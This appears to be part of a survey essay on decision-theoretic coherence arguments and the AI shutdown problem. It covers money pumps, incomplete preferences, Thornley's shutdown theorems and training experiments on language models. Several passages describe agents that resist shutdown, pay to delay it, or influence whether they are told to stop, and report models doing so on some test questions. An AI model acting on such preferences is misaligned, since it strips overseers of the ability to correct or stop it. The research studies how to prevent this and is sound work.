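Independence is harder to defend, because many people violate it and don't regret doing so when they find out. The standard example is from Allais (1953), who considered two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain (L1) and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing (L2). The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million (L3) and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million (L4), both of which pay nothing otherwise. Many people choose L1 and L4, which violates independence.

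It helps to imagine drawing one of a hundred numbered balls:

| Lottery | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| L4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On balls 1 to 11, L1 and L3 both contain a safe ticket, which pays $1 million whichever of the eleven balls comes up. L2 and L4 contain a bold ticket, which pays $5 million on ten of those balls and nothing on the other. The two choices differ only in what balls 12 to 100 pay, and independence requires that this make no difference. An expected-utility maximizer prefers L1 to L2 exactly when

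0.11u($1 million) > 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u(nothing).

Adding 0.89u(nothing) to both sides gives the condition for preferring L3 to L4. No utility function therefore fits someone who chooses L1 and L4.

*On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, defends the common choices. Choosing L2 means giving up a certain million, whereas neither option in the second choice is certain. The essay argues that an agent may reasonably care about the lottery as a whole, because the agent will receive only one result from it.

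The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of this kind, called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With the outcomes in order from worst to best,

REU(L) = u(o₁) + Σ r(P(at least as good as oᵢ)) · (u(oᵢ) − u(oᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = 2.

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is more cautious and values a lottery at the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. L1 then scores 1 and L2 scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the agent chooses L1 over L2. L3 scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and L4 scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so it chooses L4 over L3.

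### Paying to change a plan

Suppose an agent prefers L4 to L3, but prefers the safe ticket to the bold one when nothing else is at stake. It starts with L3 and pays a penny to swap it for L4. The organizer draws a ball and announces whether its number is above 11. If it is, the agent gets nothing. Otherwise, the agent has only the bold ticket, and it pays another penny to swap it for the safe one. Either way, it ends up with what L3 would have given it, minus one or two pennies.

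The agent with r(p) = p² ranks the tickets in the opposite order, since the bold one scores 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65 and the safe one scores 1. For this agent, the trader puts the million on balls 12 to 100. The agent pays to swap L2 for L1 and then, if the ball is 11 or lower, pays again to swap the safe ticket back for the bold one.

As with the drinks, an agent that sees both trades coming can refuse the first. Gustafsson's version for agents with foresight charges them for keeping to a plan. The agent that prefers the safe ticket now starts with L4:

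```
Offer 1: pay a penny to cancel offer 2 --yes--> L4, minus a penny
   | no
Draw a ball --12 to 100--> nothing
   | 1 to 11
Offer 2: swap bold ticket for safe --yes--> $1 million
   | no
bold ticket: $5 million on balls 2-11, nothing on ball 1
```

The agent predicts that it would accept offer 2, which would turn L4 into L3. It prefers L4 minus a penny to L3, so it pays the penny. It could have kept L4 for free by refusing both offers.

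Gustafsson has another pump that works however the agent ranks the two tickets. A fair coin decides whether the agent holds L3 or L2. If it holds L3, it pays a penny for L4, and if it holds L2, it pays a penny for L1. Before the toss, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, a 5 per cent chance of $5 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. The trades leave these chances unchanged, but the agent is certain to lose a penny. Because it knows it will make the trades, it would pay half a penny before the toss to stop the trader from making the offers.

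### What the pumps assume

These arguments depend on three assumptions about the agent:

- It judges each later choice only by what it can still reach, and ignores the branches it didn't take or that chance has closed. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- It knows all the offers in advance and can predict its own responses. Otherwise we could blame its losses on ignorance instead of its preferences.
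- It doesn't simply keep to a plan once it has made one.

Gustafsson also assumes that if certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, since being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. That principle is reasonable for judging preferences, but it is a poor guide to what a machine will be like, since the machine may never meet a trader who could exploit it.

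Some critics object that money-pump arguments prove too much, because even an expected-utility maximizer can lose money to an endless series of offers. A trader pays the agent more each time it accepts, but takes everything back, plus a fee, if it never stops. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight can't be required to accept every offer, because if it expected to accept all the later ones, it would do better to refuse the first. With a finite series of draws, independence protects the agent. *Money pumping* proves that if an agent that satisfies independence swaps one lottery for a better one, at least one result of the next draw leaves it with something better than it would otherwise have had. A trader therefore can't be certain to bring it back to where it started.

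### Do closed branches matter?

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, argues for independence without appealing to a trader. Hammond assumes that behaviour depends only on the available consequences, and writes that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" (quoted in McClennen 1990, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*).

Suppose that in one decision tree the agent chooses between L3 and L4 before the draw, and in another it chooses between the safe and bold tickets only after learning that the ball is 11 or lower. Both trees make the same two lotteries available, so the agent must choose the same one in each. On Hammond's assumption, it must also make the later choice as if the rest of the tree did not exist. It therefore prefers L4 to L3 only if it prefers the bold ticket to the safe one. The same reasoning applies to L2 and L1, so the agent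 cannot choose L1 over L2 and also L4 over L3. Hammond also derives a complete and transitive ranking, because the theory assumes that the agent has an acceptable choice in every possible tree. Adding continuity gives expected utility.

Hammond calls this assumption consequentialism, but it is stronger than a consequentialist choice rule, which can look at all the branches together. *On The Independence Axiom* separates two parts of the assumption: carrying out one's plans (dynamic consistency) and ignoring closed branches. Carrying out its plans is enough to protect an agent from the pump, so an agent that does this and takes closed branches into account can violate independence without losing anything. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that even both parts together are compatible with theories other than expected utility, provided that dynamic consistency covers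 only the contingencies the agent itself envisages.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that closed branches do matter. An agent that faced a risk has borne it, even if the bad result never happened. Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. When the coin favours the daughter, the son asks for another toss, since his mother prefers tossing to handing the treat over. She refuses because he has already had his chance. Similarly, an agent that chose L4 and then learns that the ball is 11 or lower can still value the bold ticket as part of L4, in which case it has no wish to swap.

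McClennen's resolute agent chooses the best plan for the whole tree and carries it out, even at points where it would choose differently if it started there. Gustafsson replies that if the agent still prefers to swap, it acts against its preference by keeping the bold ticket. If making the plan changed its preferences, then the original ones were at fault. If the plan left it unable to swap, then it had an option that wasn't in the tree, and the trader could charge for that option. And if it cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, it is giving weight to a sunk cost.

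In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma (2018) questions whether the agent has failed by its own standards. If the agent cares about a lottery's riskiness for its own sake, a choice that looks wasteful when we consider only the final outcomes may serve what it cares about. If it cares about risk only as a means to good outcomes, it can avoid the wasteful choices without adopting preferences that satisfy independence.

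The newest pump relies on the same disputed assumption. *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) considers agents that treat known and unknown chances differently. Suppose an agent would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on an untested drug working, and would rather bet on tails than on the drug failing. It then learns whether the results match, where heads matches success and tails matches failure. If they match, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet on success does. If they don't, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet on failure does, and a bet on tails pays exactly when a bet on success does. If the agent would rank heads at least as high as tails in that second case, its preference for tails over failure will disappear or reverse whatever it learns. If it would rank tails at least as high as heads, the same will happen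 to its preference for heads over success. A trader can charge the agent in advance to avoid this change. The proof requires the agent to have complete preferences and to ignore everything the news has ruled out, which the mother in Machina's example refuses to do.

For AI, the most important question is whether the agent makes a new decision at each step. Step 4 of the coherence argument assumes the agent chooses one policy at the start and follows it. An agent that does this could rank its policies by Buchak's formula. It wouldn't follow a dominated strategy, because any policy that did better in some states and worse in none would have scored higher. In the coin-and-pennies example, it would see that the trades leave its chances unchanged, and refuse to pay. Gustafsson may be right that such an agent is irrational whenever it wishes it could abandon its plan. But someone who predicts that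 capable systems will satisfy independence needs a reason to expect them to reconsider at every step and consider only what can still happen.

Even so, an agent that applied Buchak's formula to everything it would ever do might behave much like an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose its utility is proportional to money and r(p) = p². It would refuse a single coin toss that wins $2 or loses $1, because it values the toss at −$0.25. But it would value a hundred such tosses together at about $41.50, not far below their average payoff of $50. Over many small and separate risks, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Violations of independence then matter mainly for large risks, or for many risks that go wrong together.

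### Are there any coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to support step 2 of the argument. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, defines these as theorems stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley examines the cited theorems and finds that none of them states this.

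The VNM theorem connects the four axioms with expected utility, but it doesn't involve strategies, trades or losses, so it doesn't show whether violating an axiom leads to losses. The same is true of Savage's theorem and Bolker's. Dutch book arguments describe bets that are certain to lose money for someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, but these arguments restrict only beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

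Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to show that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility. Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so treated preferences without cycles as if they must rank every pair of options.

Gustafsson's book appeared after most of the claims that Thornley criticizes, and Thornley denies that it rescues them. The axioms are conditions within the VNM theorem, so anyone can accept the theorem whatever they think agents are like. A money-pump argument reaches a conclusion about agents, but it relies on further assumptions, such as separability, which may be false. Gustafsson also concludes that rational agents must satisfy the axioms, whereas the coherence argument depends on advanced machines actually satisfying them. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's cases for transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on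 completeness, which Thornley thinks no money pump can establish. They do rely on completeness to support the axioms in the form the theorem needs, although the pumps against strict cycles and Allais's pattern work without it.

A commenter on the post replied with a small theorem. Suppose a function gives the amount, positive or negative, that an agent would pay to move from any situation to any other, and the agent never pays a positive total for a round trip. Then if it would pay to go from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, it must require payment to go from the third back to the first. Otherwise that round trip would be a money pump. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes completeness, since the function gives a price for every pair of situations.

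The commenter accepts that no coherence theorems exist in Thornley's sense, but calls the definition "pretty weird". Every theorem has conditions, and people who describe one in ordinary English leave some of them out. Yudkowsky uses the term more loosely, for any result that connects avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour with having some kind of consistency. Thornley replies that some results may count as coherence theorems under this looser definition, but the argument still fails, because whichever kinds of behaviour and consistency we choose, either no theorem connects them or the theorem doesn't lead to expected utility.

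Money pumps can also be used to establish the axioms, and the VNM theorem to get from the axioms to expected utility. This reasoning is valid, and one could turn it into a theorem by stating all its assumptions, much as Hammond did without a trader. But a machine might not satisfy those assumptions. The disagreement about what to call a theorem matters much less than whether capable systems will have complete preferences and ignore closed branches.

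The alignment researcher John Wentworth says that VNM was never the main coherence theorem, because it takes probabilities as given. He has in mind results such as Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem, which are supposed to show, roughly, that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer under some probabilities or throws away resources. His point answers critics who object only that VNM assumes probabilities, but it doesn't answer Thornley, since both theorems assume a complete ranking. Wentworth also thinks the "real" coherence theorem has yet to be discovered.

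### A toy coherence theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, prove a result that involves no trades or traders. The setting is a Markov decision process without chance, in which only the state at a final time T has any value. Let V(s, t) be the value of the best final state that the agent can reach from state s at time t. Then

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t+1), over all states s′ that it can reach in one step,

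and a policy is optimal if it always moves to a state with the highest V.

According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good. For example, a robot might be able to get from any room to any other in one step, but always stay where it is. Staying in the kitchen is optimal only if no room is better than the kitchen, and staying in the hall is optimal only if no room is better than the hall. The same applies to every other room, so the robot's policy is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good.

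More generally, suppose a policy chooses A over B from one state and B over A from another. The policy can be optimal only if A and B have the same V, which means the final states it reaches from them are equally good. These equalities can form chains, and Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the policies with no goal except complete indifference are exactly those whose inconsistent choices link all the final states.

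The word "exactly" makes the theorem correct only if a cycle of choices also counts as an inconsistency, as Wentworth and Lorell count it in the last part of the proof. Suppose the robot can end in room A or B from one starting point, B or C from another, and C or A from a third, and it chooses A, B and C respectively. It never makes different choices between the same two rooms. Yet its choices are optimal only if all three rooms are equally good, because A must be at least as good as B, B at least as good as C, and C at least as good as A.

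Satisfying the theorem doesn't show that the robot has much purpose either. If the robot leaves the cellar whenever it is there but otherwise stays where it is, its policy is optimal for the goal of not ending up in the cellar. This is enough to satisfy the theorem, even though the robot is indifferent between all the other rooms.

Wentworth and Lorell's result answers the complaint that nobody will actually exploit incoherent agents, because the robot's ordinary surroundings present it with choices, and an inconsistent policy fails to achieve any goal about where the robot ends up. But the theorem assumes that only the final state matters. Commenters on Wentworth and Lorell's post point out that it rules out no policy if the robot always starts in the same place and only one route leads to each final state, because any route is then the best way to reach the final state it leads to. The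 same is true if each state records how the robot got there (see *What counts as an outcome*).

The theorem also doesn't help settle the dispute about independence, because its setting contains no lotteries. Wentworth and Lorell themselves call the lack of uncertainty the setting's most important simplification.

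## Agents without complete or continuous preferences

Gustafsson's full case for transitivity and independence assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The coherence argument therefore needs a separate reason to expect completeness. It also needs a reason to expect continuity, which an agent violates if it refuses to trade one good against another at any odds. Some AI safety researchers want to build agents that lack one of these properties, in the hope that such agents won't resist being switched off.

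### Preferential gaps

An agent that prefers neither of two options, L and M, may be indifferent between them, or it may have a preferential gap, in which case neither L ≽ M nor M ≽ L holds. *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes the two by whether a small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will choose the first pot if it gains an eleventh. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when the egg comes with a dollar. If they have to take one, they may pick arbitrarily, so their choice doesn't show that their preferences are complete.

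No single utility function represents a gap. The egg and the album would need the same number, and the egg with the dollar would then need a higher number than the album. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from the theorem and showed that some utility function still respects every preference the agent has. But that function also ranks pairs that the agent doesn't, so we can't recover the agent's preferences from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set U of utility functions:

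L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every utility function in U.

An agent with incomplete preferences can be represented by a set U of utility functions if its preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a version of continuity that says a preference can't vanish in the limit of a sequence of lotteries. The agent prefers lottery L to lottery M if every function in U gives L a higher expected utility. If some functions rank L higher and others rank M higher, the agent neither prefers one lottery to the other nor is indifferent between them.

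Recall the drinker who can't compare coffee with a gamble between tea and milk when the chance of tea is between 0.6 and 0.8. With tea at 1 and milk at 0, two utility functions are enough:

| Option | If u(coffee) = 0.6 | If u(coffee) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee for certain | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.70 chance of tea | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 chance of tea | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 chance of tea | 0.85 | 0.85 |

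The two functions disagree about coffee and the 0.70 gamble, and improving the gamble to 0.75 doesn't make them agree. At 0.85 they do.

Gaps in preferences also create a puzzle about gambles. A coin toss decides whether the egg goes in the left box and the album in the right, or the other way round, and then someone adds a dollar to the left box. Each box has an even chance of containing the egg or the album, so every function in U that values money ranks the left box higher. Yet however the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible theory of incomplete preferences violates transitivity if it obeys the principle that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. An agent with a set of utility functions satisfies transitivity but violates this principle.

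Human preferences are incomplete too, and this matters when developers train an AI system on people's choices between pairs of answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, imagine a person with two utility functions who has to choose between options she can't compare. She averages the two functions with a weight that varies a little each time, so she sometimes reverses her choice. A robot that assumes she has one utility function treats these reversals as mistakes. If it is also certain of its estimate of her utilities, deferring to her is never its best option. If she can report that two options are incomparable, and makes no real mistakes, deferring is never dominated.

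### A pump against completeness

Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar, and a trader makes two offers:

```
Offer 1: swap egg and dollar for album --no--> egg and dollar
   | yes
Offer 2: swap album for egg -------------no--> album
   | yes
  egg
```

The agent has a gap between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so it may accept both offers. It then has only the egg, although it could have kept both the egg and the dollar. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997.

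The agent's preferences allow these trades but don't require them, whereas the drinker with circular preferences could escape only by acting against a preference. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar for the album may keep the album, but it may not trade the album for the egg alone.

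The rule never makes the agent act against a preference if the agent knows the offers, looks ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It goes on only if at least one of Y and Z isn't worse than X. The rule would make it act against a preference if it excluded Y for being worse than X while the agent preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have taken X.

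An agent that follows the rule considers options it can no longer choose, which Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability forbids. McClennen's resolute agent does this too, but it may have to carry out a plan it would now prefer to drop. The rule only requires an agent to pick a particular one of two options when it prefers neither, which makes the rule much easier to defend. Anyone who expects capable agents to have complete preferences needs a reason to think those agents wouldn't follow the rule.

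### Do the gaps last?

One possible reason is that the rule makes the preferences complete in practice. An agent that once chose the album over the egg and a dollar will refuse the egg alone from then on, as if it valued the album more. After enough choices like this, an observer might be unable to tell the agent from one with complete preferences.

John Wentworth has modelled an agent with preference gaps as a committee whose members each have one of the utility functions in U and can veto any trade. This committee would refuse the first offer in the pump above, because a trade needs every member's approval. But if the committee starts with the egg and knows it can swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, a veto still blocks the first swap, so the committee misses out on the dollar.

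Wentworth and Lorell later argued that the members would agree to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose one of two trades will come up, with equal probability. The first is worth 3 to member 1 and −1 to member 2, and the second is worth −1 to member 1 and 3 to member 2.

| Policy | Expected gain, member 1 | Expected gain, member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the first | 1.5 | −0.5 |
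| Accept only the second | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both | 1 | 1 |

Each member would veto one of the trades when it came up, but both expect to gain from a contract, made in advance, to accept whichever trade is offered. A committee that makes every such contract acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

This is a good argument against vetoing trades one at a time. It is less damaging to an agent that compares whole policies, since every function in U already ranks accepting both trades above refusing both. Such an agent won't refuse both, but it can't rank the other three policies against each other and may choose any of them. Each is best for some weights, for the same geometrical reason as in the complete class theorem, so an observer can find a utility function that fits whichever policy the agent follows. But the observer infers the weights from the agent's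 choice, and an identical agent might choose differently, so no one can use them to predict the choice in advance.

Sami Petersen has worked out a choice rule of this type for whole decision trees. The agent starts with a plan that isn't worse than any other, and its later choices must fit its earlier ones. Petersen's results support the view that such an agent can avoid dominated outcomes without losing its freedom to choose between the undominated ones at the start. Offers that the agent didn't foresee are harder to deal with. If the agent turns down the egg with $1, then $2, then $3 in order to keep the album, it can no longer accept the egg with less than $3. It may still accept or refuse the egg with $4, so its past choices set a minimum price for the album but not an exact one.

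The narrowing depends on the agent remembering what it chose, so a designer who wants the gaps to last can prevent it from remembering. The training method described below works this way.

### Why completeness matters for shutdown

Gaps in an agent's preferences appeal to AI safety researchers because an agent with complete preferences will usually care whether people switch it off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about this. In the first, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. An agent that prefers what follows when nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one.

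The theorem assumes that the agent:

- thinks at least one step ahead;
- has transitive preferences that don't depend on what other options are available;
- prefers a higher chance of a better lottery;
- is indifferent to moving probability between equally good lotteries;
- doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

These conditions don't include completeness. An agent can satisfy all of them while neither preferring one of shutdown and continued operation to the other nor being indifferent between them, and without having a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

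The second theorem shows why an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between only a few pairs of short and long runs. Suppose an agent makes 0 to 5 discoveries in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more discoveries when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, a short run can tie with at most one long run, because it must then be worse than every long run with more discoveries than that one and better than every long run with fewer. So at most 6 pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30. By the first theorem, those preferences give it reasons to interfere with the button.

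Interfering usually requires a sacrifice, and the third theorem shows that a patient agent will make it. Suppose the agent would give up one fact today to find three more tomorrow, so it prefers finding five facts today and eight tomorrow, written (5, 8), to (6, 5). Suppose it would also refuse the reverse trade, so it prefers (6, 5) to (7, 2). Completeness requires it to compare (6, 5) with finding six facts today and then being shut down. If it prefers (6, 5), then by transitivity it also prefers (5, 8) to the shutdown, and will sacrifice a fact today to keep running tomorrow. If it prefers the shutdown to (6, 5), it also prefers the shutdown to (7, 2), and will sacrifice a fact today to be shut down. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. A more patient agent will sacrifice more, but patience also helps make an agent useful.

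### Gaps between runs of different lengths

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y.

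An agent like this might seem likely to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley's answer is that a competent agent never considers any length impossible. If it did, no evidence could change its mind, and it would bet everything against that length for no gain. Its real choices are therefore between lotteries that give some probability to every length. Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs one paperclip but makes a longer run more likely:

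| Action | Short run | Long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent allows it, because it gets more paperclips that way than by resisting, whether the run is short or long, and it has no preference between the two lengths. It has a property he calls Neutrality, which means that it never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

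To derive it, Thornley assumes that a competent agent won't pay to change the chances of outcomes it has no preference between. For example, someone with no preference between the flavours on an ice cream wheel won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the spin. The obvious objection is that changing probabilities can be worth paying for. In an example from James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether you return to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the $10, but paying may still be wise because it makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley replies that you prefer an intact windscreen, whereas the agent doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one.

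This reply is consistent, but Neutrality requires giving up independence as well as completeness. Suppose resisting loses the agent a paperclip only if the run is short. Both actions then include a 0.1 chance of the same long run. If we remove that shared chance, allowing shutdown gives a short run with one paperclip for certain, and resisting gives a 1/9 chance of a short run with none and an 8/9 chance of the long run. Independence would require the agent to still prefer the first, but POST agents have no preference between lotteries that cover different lengths. Thornley assumes only a weaker form of independence, for lotteries with the same chances of each length, so no set of utility functions of the kind Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok describe can represent his agent.

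Neutrality doesn't settle choices where one option is better in a short run and another is better in a long one. For example, an agent might be able to add $1 to its user's account now, or invest it and add $3 at the next step if it is still running. For such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from further assumptions. Under Neutrality+, the agent works out its expected utility for each possible run length and adds the results, ignoring how likely each length is. If utility equals dollars, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown scores 4 and resisting scores 2.

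Neutrality+ does not always keep an agent from resisting shutdown. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the best site. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut it down. The problem is harder if surviving an attempt to resist is evidence that the agent is powerful, and so will make many paperclips. If it expects 10 paperclips in that case instead of 2, resisting scores 10 and not resisting scores 4, so Neutrality+ makes it resist. Thornley expects that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. If the agent expected 11 paperclips in that case, it would choose the feeble attempt, which in his example raises its chance of a long run only from 10 to 10.01 per cent. He also expects evidence that humans approve of the agent to matter more than evidence of its power. These guesses about what agents will believe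 are reasonable but unproven.

### Training agents to have gaps

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. So far, researchers have trained only small systems with incomplete preferences.

The agent plays the same task many times without remembering its earlier plays, and earns less for repeating a length. If it collects coins worth c on play i, its reward is

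λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m,

where a is the number of earlier plays in which it chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose a long run on its first play has its second reward multiplied by 0.95 if it chooses a long run again and by 1.05 if it chooses a short one. Since it can't remember its first choice, it can't deliberately alternate. The best it can do is choose a length at random, with equal chances, and collect as many coins as possible in the time that gives it.

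In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues tried this reward on simple agents in small grid worlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, later trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. An agent could step on a button to delay its shutdown and reach more coins. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same episode length and 1 means an even split between two lengths. Agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77, about what a 79 to 21 split would give. Their shares of the coins available for their chosen length were also 11 and 18 per cent larger than those of agents rewarded only for coins. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

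An expanded version from June 2026, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training questions offered runs whose lengths were certain. Another 500 questions offered gambles like the paperclip example, where using resources to delay shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible run length.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
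|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality between definite lengths | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of questions where delaying was the likeliest answer | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The models had never trained on gambles, so this is some evidence that gaps between definite lengths lead to Neutrality, as Thornley predicted. But a neutral agent would never accept a lower score to delay shutdown, and models that sample their answers from these probabilities would still do so on between a fifth and a third of the questions. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so didn't lower its score, or raised it for every length. It may have partly learned to avoid anything that delays shutdown, which is different from Neutrality. These results also come from multiple-choice questions, which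 are very different from situations where a model has the means to resist shutdown.

The training may also make agents less useful. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent can get the maximum usefulness score while missing most of the coins. Suppose a short run yields a coin worth 2 and a long run yields one worth 4. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary agent gets 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51, but its usefulness score would be the same, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Thornley argues that agents with Neutrality+ can be useful in the ordinary sense, since they can still invest for the future. The June version leaves testing this to later work.

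### Putting one goal before all others

The drinker with a deadly milk allergy, who considers the chance of tea only to break ties, has preferences that violate continuity. We can represent these preferences with a lexicographic utility, a list of utility functions in order of priority. The agent compares expected utilities on the first function and moves on to the next only if they are equal, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that a lexicographic utility can represent any preferences that satisfy the other three VNM axioms.

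A lexicographic agent avoids any pump that would make it worse off whatever happens. If one plan gives a better result than another in every state, the better plan has a higher expected utility on the first function where their expected utilities differ. So violating continuity alone doesn't lead to a dominated strategy in this sense, and step 2 of the coherence argument fails for this axiom. The agent can still behave absurdly. The drinker would give up any chance of tea to reduce the chance of milk by one in a trillion, and if every action slightly affects every risk, the second function might never affect the agent's choices.

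Benavoli and colleagues use lexicographic utilities to put a shutdown instruction ahead of a robot's task. They first show that if the value of shutting down doesn't depend on the task, or the value of the task on shutting down, the robot's utility is a sum of two terms. To make the robot comply both when it is told to shut down and when it is told to stay on, the first term has to depend on the instruction. For example, the robot could receive a bonus for doing as it is told:

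| Instruction | Robot stays on | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on | task value + bonus | task value |
| Shut down | task value | task value + bonus |

Learning this from people's choices is difficult. If the data don't record which instruction people gave, the robot learns to prefer whichever result was more common and applies that preference in both cases.

The size of the bonus is also a problem. If disobeying lets the robot finish extra tasks worth 10 each, a bonus of 25 outweighs two tasks but not three. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but every compliant act would then have infinite utility, and the robot couldn't tell good work from bad. A lexicographic utility avoids both problems. Its first function is 1 if the robot complies and 0 if it doesn't, and its second is the value of the task. No amount of work makes up for disobedience, and the robot chooses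 the most useful of the compliant acts.

Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this works less well for vaguer rules. Every car journey has some chance of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" first might refuse to drive. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because its meaning is clear and its consequences are easier to model. But a robot that was unsure whether a shutdown would succeed would face the same difficulty, since it would put even a small increase in the chance of success ahead of everything else. They leave open how to build such a utility into a real system.

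The model also starts after the human has given the instruction. A robot that could influence the instruction might have a reason to do so, because complying earns the maximum score on the first function whatever the instruction is, and the robot can finish more tasks if nobody tells it to stop.

### Agents who have been asked to stop

Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorems describe agents that nobody has asked to shut down, and that we can learn much less from them about agents that have been asked. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it than not, but given that he has been told to drop it, he would rather drop it. Thornley's first theorem is about preferences like the dog's preference for eating it, which are not conditional on a command.

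Thorstad adds an earlier step to the theorem's setting, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous. Suppose an agent expects continuing to be worth 10 and shutting down to be worth 0. If a request convinces it that continuing has a 5 per cent chance of a disaster worth −1,000, the expected value of continuing falls to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, and it should shut down. The request also becomes part of the history. An agent that respects people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and disobeying, so it violates the theorem's assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

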